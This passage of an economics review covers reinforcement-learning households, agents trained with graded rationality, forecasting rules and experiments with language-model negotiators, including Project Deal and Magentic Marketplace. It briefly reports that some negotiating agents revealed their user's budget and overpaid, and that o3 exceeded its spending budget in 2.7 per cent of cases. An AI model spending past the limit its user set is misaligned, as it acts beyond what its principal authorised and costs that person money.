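Other economists use the opposite label for similar agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025) connects learners, which know only their own rewards, with the tradition of bounded rationality, and contrasts them with rational agents, which know the structure of the whole economy.

Some evidence suggests that learners can find the rational solution when economists already know it. Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated households to decide how much to spend, save and work. In the simplest version, the best policy is to spend 65.8 per cent of wealth each period, and a single learner came close to this after about 10,000 steps. Twenty identical households reproduced the main patterns of a classic model with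 many households, although wealth was more equal. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one household has everything, was 0.18, compared with 0.25 in the classic model.

These economies contain no rule-followers, so they don't show that learners best-respond in a mixed population. Gabriele and colleagues also write that nobody has proved in general that independent learners reach an equilibrium in such models. But the method is practical on a large scale, since training 529 different households took about two hours on one ordinary processor. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) claims training "in seconds".

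When three of the 20 households earned no return on their savings, they learned to spend almost everything they had each period. Economists often program this "hand-to-mouth" behaviour into their models as a heuristic, but these households learned it by maximising a reward. A household that never saves may therefore be making the best choice among poor options rather than following a heuristic.

### Training agents with different degrees of rationality

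Evans and Ganesh train imperfect agents deliberately. Each agent has a prior q, which is how it would act out of habit, and pays a cost for departing from it. For a single decision, the agent chooses its probabilities π to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)},$$

and the solution is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{q(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b q(b)\,e^{u(b)/\lambda}}.$$

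If the prior treats all actions equally, this is the logit form of quantal response, with 1/λ as the precision parameter. Suppose a taxi driver goes to zone B nine times in ten out of habit, although zone A pays 10 and B pays 8. She goes to A 15 per cent of the time when λ = 4, 45 per cent when λ = 1, and almost always when λ = 0.25.

Evans and Ganesh draw each agent's λ from a bell curve during training, so that skilled agents learn among unskilled ones. If they instead trained a fully rational policy and added noise afterwards, the rational agents would have learned to respond to opponents who make no mistakes. All the agents share one neural network, which takes λ as an input and so can represent every level of skill. To match a population of 100 people, a researcher has to fit only the mean and spread of the curve instead of 100 separate values.

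Evans and Ganesh fitted these two numbers to half of the data from laboratory experiments with students and tested the predictions on the other half. The table shows the typical prediction error, averaged over repeated splits.

| Experiment | Rational equilibrium | Standard reinforcement learning | Agents with varied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two competing producers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
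| Three competing producers | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cobweb market | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the supply-chain experiment, two retailers can each sell 50 units, but the supplier has only 90 and divides them in proportion to the retailers' requests. Each retailer may request up to 100. In equilibrium, each requests 100 and gets 45. Most students requested 60 to 80.

A rational retailer among these students shouldn't request 100 units either. If the other retailer requests 70, requesting 88 brings in almost exactly 50 units, while requesting 100 brings in 53, and the retailer pays for three units it can't sell. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning didn't learn this because they trained only against each other and learned the equilibrium.

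The new model should fit better than the rational equilibrium because it has two adjustable parameters and the equilibrium has none. The held-out data also come from the same experiments as the fitted data, so they don't test whether the same parameter values would predict behaviour in another market. However, the best-fitting spread was nonzero in every experiment, which favours a mixed population over one in which everybody is equally imperfect.

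Priors can also describe particular habits. In equilibrium, two competing producers each make 20 units. Students chose 20 most often, but also favoured 15 and 25. Giving the agents a prior preference for round numbers reproduced this pattern. Evans and Ganesh made this change after seeing the data, so they left it out of the comparison above.

### When a simple forecast beats a sophisticated one

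More sophisticated agents don't always do better. In *Rational Heuristics?*, Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2017) simulated an economy in which technology keeps changing and firms have poor information about one another. Firms that expected the recent past to continue did at least as well as firms with less naive forecasting rules. When firms kept re-estimating a statistical model from past data, their forecasts were worse and the economy as a whole did worse. The published version also compares the rules under structural breaks (lasting changes in how the economy works).

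Suppose, for example, that demand for a firm's product is 100 for twenty periods and then falls permanently to 80. A naive forecaster, who expects each period's demand to equal the last, is wrong once. A firm that averages all past demand still expects 96 five periods after the fall. If demand instead varies randomly around a constant average of 100, the naive forecaster's typical error is about 41 per cent larger than the averaging firm's.

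Brusatin and colleagues' learners had the advantage of being tested in the same economy they trained in, and its rules never changed. They trained for 500,000 periods, which is 125,000 years if a period is three months. The sudden rise in spending that they handled well was temporary and did not change the rules. Dosi and colleagues' firms had to learn while the economy was changing.

The two studies also improve different parts of a firm's behaviour. Dosi and colleagues gave firms a more elaborate way of forecasting, which needn't lead to better decisions. The learners made no explicit forecasts. They were rewarded directly for profit and could exploit their rivals' predictable fixed rule, so neither study refutes the other. Putting trained firms into an economy with structural breaks would show how much of their advantage survives. Their task would be harder still if rivals could switch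 freely between forecasting rules, as in Brock and Hommes's market.

### Stronger and weaker AI negotiators

Firms and consumers can now delegate bargaining to language models, which differ in ability and need no training for a particular market. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-3.5, bargain over real electronics, cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products and with five budgets. Only the seller knew the product's wholesale cost.

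Zhu and colleagues estimated how much money the gap in ability was worth by using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for each pairing shown here.

| Buyer | Seller | Price, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |

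So a weak agent cost a seller more than it cost a buyer. The paper describes the last row as a seller who "earns 14.13% less", but the figure is the drop in price, not profit. If the goods cost the seller 70 per cent of the normal price, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit by almost half. The percentages also come from average payments of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect expensive products, and the gap for a phone could be quite different.

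As a seller, o3 was exceptionally good at holding its price, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 balanced price and number of deals better and made the highest total profit of any model, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with goods that people owned. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents posted offers and haggled in a company chat for a week without asking the employees to approve anything.

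Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the Opus-only markets was real, and the employees exchanged the goods its agents had agreed to trade, in 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody lost money by having Haiku, because the deals in the Haiku markets were not carried out.

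The four markets produced 782 deals at an average price of $20.05. Anthropic estimated the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku by comparing the same people or the same items across markets. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
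| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price effects are about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, so a weak agent hurt buyers and sellers about equally, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may also have found better opportunities.

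Participants represented by Haiku mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 means fair to both parties, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. When they made this comparison, they could see the results of all four markets but didn't know which model had represented them.

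This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. The result would have been statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the test could easily miss a moderate preference. People may also care more about getting an item they want than about saving a few dollars. In a real market they would be even less likely to notice a difference, because they would see only one set of results.

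The choice of model mattered more than whether an agent was told to bargain aggressively. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the chance of a sale or to the price, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

The experiment doesn't show whether Haiku's users would have been better off without Opus in the market. Testing that would require a fifth market with only Haiku agents. Some of the price difference might remain there, since Haiku could be bad at selling to anyone, but any money a seller lost this way would stay with a buyer who also used Haiku.

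### A capable agent need not be an equilibrium player

These experiments rank agents against one another but don't show whether any of them follows an equilibrium policy. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Anthropic measured how far the strong agents fell short of a best response, and the agents' behaviour suggests that the gap can be large.

A buyer with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 product should bargain just as hard as one with exactly $1,000, provided the seller doesn't know either budget. But Zhu and colleagues' agents got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. The strongest bargainers didn't pay above the list price, but they weren't the most reliable at obeying instructions. o3 exceeded its budget in 2.7 per cent of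 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

Bargaining theory also predicts that an agent with a good alternative gets a better price. If a seller would accept $20,000 for a car and a buyer would pay $30,000, an even split of the gains gives $25,000. If someone else offers the seller $26,000, the even split rises to $28,000. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the agents' alternatives and time pressure, and found that most models ignored these advantages in their opening offers. They conceded more when they were in a strong position than when they were in a weak one.

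In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents that didn't know the other side's limit did better than agents that knew it. The uninformed agents opened with offers beyond that limit in 66 to 71 per cent of trials, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides were fully informed. Not knowing the limit committed the uninformed agents to a tough position, as fixed output did for the stubborn firm. Once the informed agents knew a deal was possible, they seemed to settle for reaching one and didn't press for better terms.

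The way agents communicate can also affect how they split the gains from trade. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) removed free-text messages from supply-chain bargaining and left only structured offers. The buyer's share of the gains fell from 51.4 to 45.9 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash and from 53.9 to 50.2 per cent with Gemini-3-Pro, but five other models showed no detectable change. Bargaining results therefore describe how a model behaves in a particular market rather than how rational it is in general.

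*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer benchmark. In this simulated market from Microsoft, AI agents search for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, and other agents represent the businesses. Each customer needs certain items and features and gets no value from a purchase that lacks any of them, so the best choice is the cheapest business that offers them all. When given the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible total value for customers.

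The agents did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still when it returned more results. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A rational buyer could ignore the extra 97 results, so they shouldn't hurt her.

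This is partly because the agents took the first acceptable offer. Across the models tested, they chose the first proposal to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. This doesn't harm the customer if all the proposals are equally good, but with a long list, the first reply is more likely to come from a business that suits the customer poorly.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A rational business in such a market would spend money on answering quickly before spending on lower prices or better food. The businesses in their experiment didn't learn from past sales, so they couldn't exploit this advantage.
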